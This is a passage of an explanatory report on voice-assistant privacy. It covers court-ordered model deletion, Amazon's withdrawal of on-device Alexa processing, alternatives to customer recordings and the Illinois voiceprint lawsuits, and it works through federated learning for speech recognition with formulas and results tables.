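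US regulators have ordered companies to delete models several times. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without parental consent. A settlement with Amazon's camera company Ring, announced the same day as the Alexa settlement, required Ring to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The Alexa settlement did not require Amazon to delete Alexa's models, possibly because the government accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings too long, not of collecting them unlawfully.

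The narrators and journalists suing Amazon over its speech synthesisers are now asking for the same remedy, a court order to destroy or retrain the models. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the plaintiffs' voiceprints are in the models' parameters and cannot be deleted separately. The research on synthesisers makes this claim more plausible than it would be for a recogniser, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Amazon used their recordings.

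An order to delete a recogniser would also have to deal with the models trained on its output. Companies use recognisers to produce pseudo-labels, which are machine-made transcripts for training other models. A recogniser trained on unlawful recordings could therefore influence those models even if they never process the original audio. The definition of "data product" in the Alexa order is broad enough to include such transcripts and models, but the order uses the term only to limit what Amazon may build after a deletion.

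## Collecting less: on-device recognition and substitute training data

A company does not have to delete recordings it never collected, and it can collect fewer in two ways. On-device recognition turns speech into text on the phone or speaker, so the company can answer a request without receiving the audio. Substitute training data, such as paid or synthetic speech, lets the company improve the recogniser without customers' audio. A company can do one without the other. An iPhone can transcribe the insulin command on the device while Apple still asks the user to share audio for training, and a company that trains only on paid recordings may still send every command to its servers.

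### How recognisers became small enough for a phone

Amazon's *Select On-device Spoken Language Understanding Topics* (2022) describes older recognisers as having separate parts. One model estimated which speech sounds were in the audio, a dictionary listed how to pronounce each word, and a language model scored sequences of words. Software combined these into a large map of possible sentences and searched it for the best match. Google's version took up nearly 2 GB.

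A neural transducer replaces all the parts with one network. At each step it combines a summary of the audio, e(t), with a summary of the text it has written so far, p(u):

scores = W · tanh(A·e(t) + B·p(u))

W, A and B are tables of parameters learned in training. Each score is for a letter or word fragment, except one, which is for a "blank". If the blank scores highest, the network writes nothing and moves on to the next moment of audio. Otherwise it writes the highest-scoring letter or fragment and scores again. After "insul", for example, the text so far makes both "in" and "ation" plausible, and the network uses the audio to choose between them. The network doesn't need the map because it has learned spelling and likely word order itself.

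Google's transducer took up 450 MB after training. Engineers then reduced it to 80 MB, mostly through quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely:

w ≈ s × q

Here q is a whole number from −128 to 127, which needs 8 bits instead of the usual 32, and s is a scale that many parameters share. Running on a single processor core, the compressed model transcribed speech faster than people speak. Google put it into the keyboard of its Pixel phones in March 2019. Two months later, Google said it had cut the models behind Google Assistant from 100 GB to 0.5 GB, and that the new version answered up to ten times faster.

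Distillation, another way to shrink a model, trains a small model to imitate a large model's outputs on the training data. *On-device constrained self-supervised speech representation learning for keyword spotting via knowledge distillation* applied this method to Alexa's wake-word detector, using 16,600 hours of Amazon's own recordings. A model that protects privacy by running on the device may therefore still depend on a large archive of recordings for its training.

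Apple announced in June 2021 that recent iPhones would process Siri audio locally by default, starting that autumn. It did not give a model size. In 2023, its engineers described a recogniser that ran more than five times faster than real time on a wearable device.

Amazon began with new hardware, putting a chip called the AZ1 in its 2020 Echo. Amazon said the chip would save hundreds of milliseconds per response. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon builds custom AZ1 ‘neural edge’ processor into its new Echo speaker* (2020), it processed speech twice as fast as its predecessor with a twentieth of the power and 85% less memory. Amazon also described a recogniser that uses a network that needs less computation wherever the audio is easy.

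Amazon Science's *On-device speech processing makes Alexa faster, lower-bandwidth* gives three reasons for recognizing speech locally: it is faster, it uses less data, and it helps in cars with patchy connections. Three seconds of uncompressed speech, at 16,000 two-byte measurements a second, takes 96,000 bytes, while the text of the insulin command takes 37 bytes.

Accuracy did not seem to be an obstacle either. Shehzad Mevawalla, who ran Alexa's speech recognition, said the on-device model had "the same or better accuracy than what runs in the cloud", according to VentureBeat's *Amazon embraces end-to-end models to improve Alexa's speech recognition*.

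### Amazon withdraws the local option

In 2021 Amazon added a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" (SlashGear, *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*). With the setting on, the Echo transcribed requests itself. It still sent the transcript to Amazon's servers (Gánem, 2025, *Amazon to End Alexa’s “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*). According to Amazon's help text, some audio could go there too (quoted in Tsai, *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*).

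Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025. It told the setting's users that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". The setting had worked on only three models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15), and only in the United States in English. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports Amazon's figure that less than 0.03% of customers used it. That figure is a poor measure of demand, because most customers could not have chosen the setting.

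Amazon automatically switched these users to "Don't save recordings". Under this option, the Echo sends audio to the cloud and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. Amazon's email said it would also delete any recordings it had already saved, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa*. That headline overstates the change, since a server can process a recording without anyone listening to it. If Amazon does as it promised, the change did not give it any more audio to train on. However, accidental recordings from these homes, including the voices of guests, now reach Amazon as audio.

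The withdrawal came as Amazon was launching Alexa+, the version of the assistant built on large language models. According to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*, Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, explained that requests would go to servers running Amazon's and Anthropic's models. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon*, a commentary from the Australian National University, also describes the withdrawal as an attempt to make Echo speakers profitable.

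Amazon's explanation accounts for sending the request to a server but not for sending the audio, since the server could have worked from a transcript, as it did under the old setting. Amazon may have wanted the audio for two reasons. Maintaining a separate system for so few customers costs money, and some newer models take in speech directly, so they can use tone and pauses that a transcript leaves out. Gánem reports that Amazon says Alexa+ relies on advanced voice recognition. This fits the second reason, but Amazon has not publicly compared Alexa+ with and without the audio.

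Bastius (2025), in *Alexa Now Sends All Recordings to Amazon*, argues that the change may violate GDPR. Bastius co-founded a company that sells GDPR compliance services, and overlooks that German customers never had the setting. GDPR also doesn't require consent for every step of answering a request. The data minimisation argument is better, because if Amazon's local model was as accurate as the one on its server, Amazon needs another reason why sending audio is necessary.

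### Why large language models need servers

The difficulty is mainly memory. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one it has to read its parameters from memory. This gives a rough upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory speed / size of the parameters read

A phone that can read 60 GB a second could produce up to 40 tokens a second with a 1.5 GB model (3 billion parameters of 4 bits each), which is faster than most people read. A model with 200 billion such parameters would take up 100 GB. It would not fit in the phone's memory, and if it did, it would produce about one token every two seconds. Some large models are faster because they read only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the device still has to store all of them.

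Smart speakers have less computing power than phones, and Washington University in St. Louis gives this as the reason Amazon wants to process requests in the cloud. But Amazon announced Echo devices with more powerful AI chips in September 2025, and a 3-billion-parameter model can handle a simple reminder. An assistant still has to contact servers to book a table or search the web, but it doesn't have to send them a recording.

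### What a private server offers

Apple's answer is Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the device. It works as follows:

1. The phone obtains the encryption keys of several servers, with a signed record of the software each one is running.
2. It checks that this software appears in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address.
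4. A server decrypts the request, returns an answer and deletes the data. It has no tool that would let Apple's staff look inside while it runs.

In an ordinary privacy policy, a company promises not to keep or listen to recordings. This design makes that promise much harder to break, because a phone will not send data to a server running unlisted software. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

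Users still have to trust the company's chips and rely on researchers to find any flaws in the published software. The server also processes personal data, so GDPR still applies. But a request that nobody can keep cannot enter a training set or reach a reviewer, so a company that sends all its requests to private servers must get its training data elsewhere.

### What runs on the device in December 2026

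All the main assistants detect the wake word locally, at least in a first check. They differ in what happens to the command:

| | Transcribing the command | Working out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa on Echo speakers | Amazon's servers | Amazon's servers, with other companies' models for some Alexa+ requests |
| Siri on recent iPhones | On the phone, in supported languages | On the phone for simple requests, otherwise on servers |
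| Gemini on phones | At least partly on Google's servers | Mostly Google's servers |

Amazon says in its 2026 FAQs that Alexa devices send recordings to the cloud, where Amazon transcribes them. Customers can keep audio at home by pressing a button that cuts power to the microphones, but then they can't use Alexa by voice.

Tsai believes that Siri on recent iPhones sends only transcripts, which fits Apple's practice of storing transcripts by default but audio only with permission. Tsai also complains that Siri sends Apple many requests that a phone could handle alone. Google offers an optional setting for saving Gemini audio, which implies that its servers receive at least some of it. Pixel phones can, however, transcribe dictation offline.

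### Paid and donated speech

The most direct substitute for customers' recordings is speech from people who agreed to be recorded. Mozilla's Common Voice project has collected more than 30,000 hours in over 130 languages from volunteers, and anyone can use the recordings for free. Most volunteers read sentences from a screen, so the transcript exists in advance, but reading aloud sounds different from calling out a command to a voice assistant across a kitchen.

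Paying people to record speech gives a company more control over who speaks and where than using customers' recordings does. The University of Illinois pays people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease to record speech for its Speech Accessibility Project, which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund. Few collections of customers' recordings would include enough of these speakers. No company appears to have published the error rates of two otherwise identical recognisers, one trained on paid recordings and the other on customers' recordings.

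If the speech is spontaneous, the company also has to pay for transcripts. Commercial transcribers in the United States charge roughly $1.50 to $2 a minute, so 10,000 hours would cost:

10,000 × 60 × $1.50 to $2 = $900,000 to $1.2 million

Large companies can easily afford this, but a million hours at the same price would cost $90 million to $120 million.

A company that pays speakers can still be sued for misleading them. In 2019 and 2020, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accepted jobs on the freelance site Fiverr from people who turned out to work for Lovo, an AI voice company. They sued after Lovo allegedly sold clones of their voices. A federal court dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them pursue claims for breach of contract and commercial use of their identities, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). The case has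 been on hold since May 2026, when Lovo filed for bankruptcy with estimated assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). A contract for training recordings should name the models and products the company intends to build and specify whether they will imitate the speaker.

### Public recordings

Podcasts, broadcasts and online videos offer far more speech than volunteers do. OpenAI trained the first version of its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. This material is cheap to collect and includes many accents and subjects.

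Public audio includes less speech from across a room than voice assistant recordings do. In OpenAI's tests, the second version of the large Whisper model had a word error rate of 2.7% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties. In a fairer comparison, using meetings that researchers recorded with two kinds of microphone, its error rate was 16.9% with headsets and 36.4% with a microphone further away. Training on 680,000 hours of public audio therefore did not solve the problem, but customers' recordings might not have closed the gap either, because distance makes speech harder for any recogniser.

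### The Illinois lawsuits over public recordings

Training on public recordings can also lead to lawsuits. Between 11 and 13 May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in federal court in Chicago. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) lists the defendants as Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the broadcaster Carol Marin and Yohance Lacour, whose podcast won a Pulitzer Prize.

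The plaintiffs allege that the companies extracted voiceprints from their recordings to train voice models, without the written notice and consent that BIPA requires. The complaint against Nvidia concerns publicly available recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). The complaint against Amazon adds claims under Illinois laws on publicity rights, consumer fraud and deceptive trade practices, and a claim of unjust enrichment.

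To show the scale of Amazon's training, Loevy & Loevy, the plaintiffs' lawyers, cite Amazon's statement that it trained one speech synthesiser, BASE TTS, on 100,000 hours of public domain speech. A recording can be free of copyright and still contain a living person's voice. The plaintiffs seek damages under five parts of BIPA for each person, and believe that the class has hundreds of thousands of members. With 200,000 members, damages at the lower rate for negligence would be:

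200,000 × 5 × $1,000 = $1 billion

They would be $5 billion at the higher rate for reckless or intentional violations. These figures apply only if the plaintiffs win on every part and the court accepts their way of counting.

The companies' main defence is that nobody has shown they used these recordings. Apple's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" (The American Bazaar, *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training*, 2026). In late July, Google and Meta asked the court to dismiss their cases (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). Google argued that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the complaint contains no facts showing it extracts voiceprints (Drecksler, *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits*, 2026).

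The plaintiffs base the allegation on "information and belief" and acknowledge that the companies have not revealed exactly where their training audio came from, according to MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training*. Only the companies have the records that could fill this gap in the evidence, and the plaintiffs can demand them if judges let the cases continue. But if judges dismiss the cases for lack of detail, a company will be safer the less it discloses about its training data.

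Even with proof of use, the plaintiffs would have to show that the models contain or produced voiceprints. Meisel reports that industry experts expect the cases to depend on whether the voiceprints are identifiable. That may help makers of recognisers, since the plaintiffs' own law firm, Loevy + Loevy, acknowledges in *BIPA AI* that some tools transcribe words without creating a biometric identifier. Still, Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports that the Google complaint covers Google Assistant and Gemini Live, so the cases are relevant to makers of voice assistants.

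In August the nine cases were split among seven judges, and Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all. As of December 2026, no ruling on the requests for dismissal appears to be public.

Other states' laws may matter too. The CCPA generally exempts publicly available information, but not biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

### Synthetic speech

A speech synthesiser can produce unlimited training data from text, with perfect transcripts, for little more than the cost of computing. This data works especially well for teaching new words. In *SynthASR* (2021), Amazon researchers used synthetic speech to teach a recogniser the names of medicines. This reduced errors on that task by more than 65% in relative terms, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A company could probably teach its recogniser a word like "insulin" this way without using any customer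 recordings.

Synthetic speech is a weaker substitute when used for general training. In *Generating Synthetic Audio Data for Attention-Based Speech Recognition Systems*, Rossenbach, Zeyer and colleagues (2020) took a recogniser trained on 100 hours of audiobooks and compared adding synthetic speech with adding real recordings of similar material. The synthetic speech produced a little over half the improvement that the real recordings did, and audiobooks are an easy case because the speakers read clearly.

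Synthesisers have improved since then, but Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues write in *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026) that synthetic speech is still poor at reproducing personal speaking patterns and the effects of different rooms and devices. They base this on three studies from 2024 and 2025, not on a test of their own, and they work at Apple, which has an interest in learning from users' devices.

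Engineers can imitate rooms to some extent. They take clean speech x, combine it with a measured or calculated echo pattern h, and add noise n:

y = x ∗ h + n

The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the speech, as happens when sound reflects off the walls of a room. Google simulated millions of rooms to train the recogniser for its first Home speaker, and reported large improvements on both real and simulated recordings. The echo formula does not capture people's speaking habits, such as hesitating before the name of a medicine or talking while chewing, which are harder to simulate.

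Synthetic speech also doesn't remove the legal risk entirely, because the synthesiser learned from real voices. If the Illinois plaintiffs win, a company that buys synthetic speech will need to know whose recordings its supplier used.

### Machine-made transcripts

A company can use machine-made transcripts, or pseudo-labels, instead of human listeners, but it still needs the audio and may want more of it as a result. In 2019 two Amazon researchers trained a model on 7,000 hours of speech with human transcripts and a million hours without them. The extra speech reduced errors by 10% to 20%, with the largest gains in noisy conditions.

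Pseudo-labels also pass on the mistakes of the model that made them (the teacher), such as "insulation" for "insulin". Developers can discard transcripts that the teacher scores as low-confidence, but this also removes many of the most useful clips. Bae and colleagues found that transcription errors can build up until training fails, unless the company regularly trains the model on correctly transcribed speech as well.

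The four options compare as follows:

| Source | Scale | Main cost | Evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid or donated speech | Over 30,000 hours in Common Voice | Speakers, and about $90 to $120 per hour for human transcripts | No direct comparison with customers' speech |
| Public recordings | 680,000 hours for the first Whisper | Low to collect, but with legal risk | Whisper's error rate more than doubled with a distant microphone |
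| Synthetic speech | Limited only by computing | Computing | A little over half the benefit of real audiobook recordings |
| Machine-made transcripts | A million hours at Amazon | Computing | Repeats the teacher's errors and still needs audio |

A company that wants to fix the "insulation" error could have a synthesiser say a list of medicines in many voices, add simulated kitchen echoes and mix the result with paid recordings. It would still need real commands to check that the fix works, but around 10,000 clips from people who have opted in would be enough to measure this precisely. Synthetic speech is much less likely to help with a customer whose illness has slurred their speech, or who talks to an old tablet beside a running tap. Bae and colleagues give this gap as a reason to train on users' own devices.

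## Training on users' devices with federated learning

Federated learning trains a model while keeping the recordings on users' devices. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it, along with its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They recommended federated learning for data that are private, that are more useful for training than anything the company could get elsewhere, and that users label through normal use. Voice commands meet the first two conditions much better than the third, since users don't transcribe their own requests.

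### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server picks a random sample of the available devices and sends each one the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own clips for several steps, adjusting the parameters a little each time.
3. Each device subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it ended up with, and sends the difference to the server as its model update.
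4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more clips, and adds the result to the model.

As a formula:

w_new = w + η × Σ (n_k / n) × (w_k − w)

Here w is the parameter the server sent out, w_k is its value on device k after local training, n_k is the number of clips on that device, and n is the total number of clips across the sampled devices. The server scales the step by η, which is 1 in the simplest version.

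Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three phones take part in a round:

| Phone | Clips | Parameter after local training | Model update | Update × share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
| B | 30 | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.012 |
| C | 60 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.030 |

The last column adds up to 0.028, so the new parameter is 0.528. Training on phone B's clips lowered the parameter, but the average raised it, so the new model probably fits B's owner slightly less well than the old one did. Phone C had the most influence because its owner talks to the assistant most. Some systems weight every phone equally, which here would give an average update of 0.037 and a new parameter of 0.537.

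Communication is slow, so phones can take several training steps before sending each update. McMahan and colleagues, who assumed that a phone could upload at most 1 MB a second, found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The disadvantage is that each phone's copy of the model drifts towards its own user's data. Averaging the copies also works only if they started from the same parameters. When the researchers averaged two models for recognising handwritten digits, the result was better than either model if both had started from the same random parameters, but bad if they had started from different ones.

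### Why speech is difficult

Nearly all the clips on a phone come from one person, with one accent and one microphone, so updates from different phones can pull the model in different directions. Engineers training on a server can avoid this by mixing thousands of speakers in every batch of clips. *Federated Learning in ASR* (2021) compared two common types of recogniser with very different designs and found that they behaved similarly in federated training, which suggests that the conflicting updates aren't caused by a particular design.

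Recognisers are also large, often with more than 100 million parameters, whereas a wake-word detector may have 320,000. At four bytes each, 122 million parameters take up 488 MB. A phone has to download all of that, then upload an update of the same size unless engineers shrink it. Training also needs more memory than transcribing, because the phone has to keep intermediate results to work out how to change each parameter.

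The set of available phones also keeps changing, because phones usually train only while they are charging, idle and on an unmetered connection. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English tend to plug in their phones at different times, so the available accents vary with the hour.

Finally, the clips have no transcripts, and nobody at the company can listen to them to write any. Engineers also can't inspect the clips to find out why training went wrong.

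### Wake-word detectors

Researchers started with wake-word detectors, which are small and need only a yes-or-no label for each clip. *Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting* (Leroy, Coucke and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Snips, a French voice assistant company. The researchers asked 1,774 people to record "Hey Snips" and other short sentences on their own devices, then simulated federated training with 1,374 of them. Each round included a tenth of these users. After about 100 rounds, the detector caught 95% of the wake words with five false alarms per hour on a difficult set of recordings.

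Each user would have taken part in about ten rounds and uploaded roughly 8 MB in total. In one comparison, the detector caught 30% of wake words after 100 rounds when the server simply averaged users' updates, but 93.5% when it used a method that adjusts the step for each parameter according to earlier rounds. Snips did not solve how to label clips on real devices.

To label the clips, Google used a teacher model trained on human labels. *Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2020) simulated federated training with 1.5 million clips from 8,000 speakers. The federated detector missed 1.4% of wake words when trained on human labels, about as few as a centrally trained one, and 2.1% when trained on the teacher's labels.

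Two years later, Google trained a detector on real Android phones, using only those whose owners had opted in (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2022, *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*). Each phone saved a short clip when Google Assistant activated or nearly activated, and deleted it after 63 days. The median phone held 175 clips, or about five minutes of audio. Phones normally overwrite near-activations within seconds, so federated learning caused them to store more audio, although only locally.

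Nearly 300,000 phones a day were available for training. Each round used 400 of them, and training from random parameters took about a week. A teacher model labelled the clips, and the phones discarded those whose labels were probably wrong. One clue was whether the user had repeated the wake word a few seconds later, which suggests that the phone had missed it. To find out which clues were reliable, Google had 117 people listen to their own clips and label 11,908 of them. If Google's server had accepted the wake word, for example, the label was right 99% of the time. The filter removed 60% of the training clips.

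The phones' clips also included no ordinary conversation that sounded nothing like the wake word, and no recordings from smart speakers, where Google also wanted the detector to work. Google therefore trained in parallel on recordings on its servers and combined the two models after each round.

In a live test, the combined model reduced an indirect measure of false wakes by 19% to 23% compared with a centrally trained one. Its effect on genuine activations was unclear, somewhere between a 10% fall and a 4% rise. A model that learned only from phones also reduced false wakes among real users, by 7% to 10%, although it had done worse than the central model on Google's test recordings. The researchers suspect that those recordings resembled the server's training data too closely. If so, a company that relies on laboratory tests could underestimate the benefit of training on devices.

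### Full recognisers in simulation

Guliani, Beaufays and Motta (2020), in *Training Speech Recognition Models with Federated Learning*, tested a recogniser with 122 million parameters at Google. They used LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings with transcripts, and treated each of its 2,338 training speakers as a separate device. These are the word error rates on clearly read speech:

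| Training | WER |
|---|---|
| Central | 4.8% |
| Federated | 6.8% |
| Federated, with at most 32 clips per speaker in a round | 6.2% |
| The same, with random noise added to the parameters during local training | 4.6% |

Limiting the clips keeps any one speaker from changing a copy of the model too much. The researchers say the noise has a similar effect; it is unrelated to privacy. The central model had used such noise from the start, but the first federated model had not, so differences between speakers may explain only part of the initial two-point loss.

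In this design, each device would have exchanged about 960 MB with the server per round. Federated dropout can reduce this load. Each device trains a smaller version of the model, and the server combines these into a full-sized one. *Enabling On-Device Training of Speech Recognition Models with Federated Dropout* (2021) found that this offers a useful compromise between accuracy and the load on devices. The smaller versions can also be accurate enough to use on less powerful phones.

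### Learning from corrections on real phones

People who dictate messages often correct the text by hand. If someone changes "insulation" to "insulin", the phone has the audio, the wrong transcript and the right one, and nobody else has had to listen to the recording. *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2023) describes using such corrections to train a Google speech recogniser on users' devices.

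The researchers first trained on every edited clip, and the recogniser quickly got much worse. Many edits do not correct a recognition error. For example, a user who changes "eight" to "nine" may have decided to take the insulin later, and a model trained on this edit learns to transcribe "eight" as "nine". The researchers then kept only edited clips that contained one of 241 words the recogniser was likely to get wrong, mostly recent names such as that of the footballer Kylian Mbappé.

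This lowered the WER on test sentences containing those words from 17.5% to 16.1%. But the overall WER rose from 4.4% to 4.6%, because the training overwrote some of what the recogniser had learned before. Averaging the new model with the original brought it back to 4.4%. When the team repeated the experiment with a better starting model, the training overwrote more, and the overall WER rose from 3.5% to 4.4%. Training on the server's transcribed speech during the same rounds prevented this.

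The method works slowly for rare words. It corrected all test errors for most words that appeared in at least 100 training clips, but about half of the 241 words had not appeared in any clip after 300 rounds. The test sentences were synthetic speech, so the improvement for real speakers could differ.

Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World*, went further with a 130-million-parameter recogniser on users' smartphones. Training all of it took 1.34 GB of memory and a 72 MB upload. Google therefore froze most of the part that analyses the audio, and trained only its top layer and the part that produces text:

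| What the phone trains | Download | Upload | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 200 MB | 72 MB | 1.34 GB |
| The text part and one audio layer | 231 MB | 29 MB | 727 MB |
| The text part only | 247 MB | 16 MB | 677 MB |

The download grew because the parameters that the phone trains need higher precision than the frozen ones. In each round, 128 phones trained on two clips each, so a round covered only 256 clips. The server made up for this by weighting the clips. Each word in the corrected text added to its clip's weight:

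weight = (1 − accuracy) / frequency

Each word's weight is (1 − accuracy) / frequency, where accuracy is how often the existing recogniser gets the word right and frequency is the word's share of corrections. Suppose the recogniser gets "insulin" right 60% of the time and the word makes up one correction in 1,000. Its weight is 0.4 / 0.001, or 400. A word with 95% accuracy that makes up one correction in 100 has a weight of 5. Without this weighting, common words would outweigh rare ones when the server averages the updates.

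On clips containing words that users had corrected, the WER fell from 17.5% to 14.9%. Basic federated training reached only 17.2%, so most of the gain came from choosing and weighting the clips. The overall WER stayed at 4.4%. With more rounds of training, recognition of the difficult words kept improving but overall accuracy began to fall, so the researchers used the model from before that point.

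This is good evidence that training on real phones can fix particular words, but not that it makes a recogniser better in general. The method also depends on a screen and a keyboard. Someone whose smart speaker mishears "insulin" will repeat the command or give up, and in either case the device doesn't receive the correct text.

### How far federated training falls behind

Apple researchers Pelikan, Azam and colleagues measured the remaining gap between federated and central training with a larger model in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023, published at NeurIPS 2025). They simulated federated training of a 250-million-parameter recogniser on LibriSpeech and the English, French and German parts of Common Voice. Each simulated device held one speaker's recordings, all with correct transcripts. They limited most training runs to 2,000 rounds because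 each round takes a long time on real phones. At worst, WER was about 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher with federated training than with central training, without the noise that differential privacy adds.

The gap between federated and central training narrowed most when the model had already been trained on speech on the server, even quite different speech, and when more devices took part in each round. For example, a model trained on 100 hours of audiobooks had a WER of 61.2% on English recordings from Common Voice. Federated training on Common Voice, with 1,024 devices in each round, reduced this to 18.9%, compared with 17.8% for central training.

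Differences between speakers reduced accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the clips so that each device held a random mixture of voices, accuracy improved in every setting they tried. The improvement was smaller when more devices took part, since a large sample of devices already contains a mixture of voices.

An average WER can conceal a much larger loss for some people. Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, studied 16 people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. Each simulated device held one person's recordings of single words, with transcripts:

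| How intelligible the speakers are | WER, central | WER, federated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64.03% | 72.39% | 8.36 |
| Low | 34.89% | 38.78% | 3.89 |
| Medium | 21.37% | 22.78% | 1.41 |
| High | 6.05% | 6.71% | 0.66 |
| All | 28.87% | 32.04% | 3.17 |

The speakers who were hardest to understand lost the most accuracy. Sending updates after every batch of clips almost eliminated the overall gap, but training then took about nine times as long.

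A follow-up study, *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zhong, Geng et al., 2026), replaced the single shared model with partly personalized ones. All speakers shared the lower layers, while each speaker's upper layers came from an average that favoured similar speakers. Compared with an improved version of the earlier method, this reduced the WER for the least intelligible group from 71.50% to 69.03%, still well above the 64.03% achieved by central training.

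These results weaken one of the better arguments for federated learning, that it reaches people whose speech is hard to imitate or buy. It does reach their recordings, but a model averaged over many phones suits unusual speakers least. The experiment had only 16 people, so it can't show how large the loss would be in a product with millions of users, where such speakers would be a much smaller share of each round. A company may do better to pay volunteers with unusual speech for recordings, as the University of Illinois does.

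### Training without transcripts

User corrections cover only a few clips. For the rest, the device has to generate its own transcripts, or pseudo-labels, and there are many more ways to get a sentence wrong than a yes-or-no label. Bae and colleagues studied this problem at Apple in September 2026. In their set-up, the server trains a starting model on a small amount of transcribed speech, while the devices hold only audio. In every round, each sampled device transcribes its clips with a teacher model, trains on those transcripts and sends an update. The server averages the updates and, in some rounds, then trains the model further on the transcribed speech.

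They compared three main kinds of teacher:

- A global teacher is the same on every device and doesn't change during a round. It is a slowly moving average of the server's models: after each round, the new teacher is 99% the old teacher and 1% the latest model.
- An online teacher is the copy that the device is currently training, so its transcripts can change after every step.
- A transitioning teacher is global for a set number of rounds, such as 2,000, and online after that.

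An online teacher adapts to the user. After a few training steps on one person's clips, it may recognise their accent well enough to output "insulin" where the global teacher would still output "insulation". But it can also reinforce its own mistakes, so earlier researchers avoided using one.

In a test with 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks on the server and 860 hours of untranscribed ones on the devices, the online teacher's final WER was 2.88 points lower than the global teacher's. Its advantage depended on how good the starting model was. With Common Voice on the devices, the online teacher's WER was 2.52 points better when the server had 100 hours of audiobooks, but 0.61 points worse when it had 960 hours. A strong starting model already transcribes well, while an online teacher needs time to adapt to unfamiliar speech. The transitioning teacher did better than both in the 960-hour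 case, although its lead shrank to less than half a point once the researchers improved the server's part of the training.

To find out how often the server has to train on correct transcripts when devices use an online teacher, the researchers varied the chance that it did so in each round of the audiobook test:

| Chance of server training in a round | WER |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training diverged |
| 0.1 | 12.8% |
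| 0.3 | 10.27% |

Here, "diverged" means that errors compounded until the recogniser was useless. When the server had a chance of 0.2 or more of training in each round, the WER settled between 10% and 11%, so the server needs to train fairly often but not in every round. A company using this method must therefore keep some transcribed speech from paid speakers, or from customers who have agreed to human review, for as long as it trains.

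The kind of speech on the server mattered too. Training succeeded with audiobooks on the server and TED talks on the devices, but diverged when the two were swapped. In the failed run, the recogniser eventually wrote almost nothing, so nearly all its errors were missing words. The researchers traced the problem to the server's own training steps. Engineers often blank out parts of the audio during training to make a recogniser more robust, but too much blanking, or too few clips per step, made the transcripts unstable. The online teacher failed on five of the 11 dataset combinations with the original settings, but worked on all 11 with more clips per step and less blanking.

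The improved method beat the strongest earlier one on nine of the 11 pairs. When the server and the devices held the same kind of speech, it reduced the WER by an average of 20.8% in relative terms, but this average covers only two pairs, with reductions of 39% and 2%. When they held different kinds, the average reduction was 10.0%. Three of these nine pairs had Common Voice on the server and improved by 23% to 36%, while the other six ranged from 8% worse to 5% better.

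Five of the pairs show how much the missing transcripts still cost:

| Transcribed speech on the server | Speech on the devices | WER, strongest earlier method | WER, improved online teacher | WER with correct transcripts on the devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Audiobooks | 15.26% | 9.25% | 7.39% |
| Common Voice | Common Voice | 22.32% | 21.84% | 18.28% |
| Audiobooks | TED talks | 8.21% | 7.79% | 6.46% |
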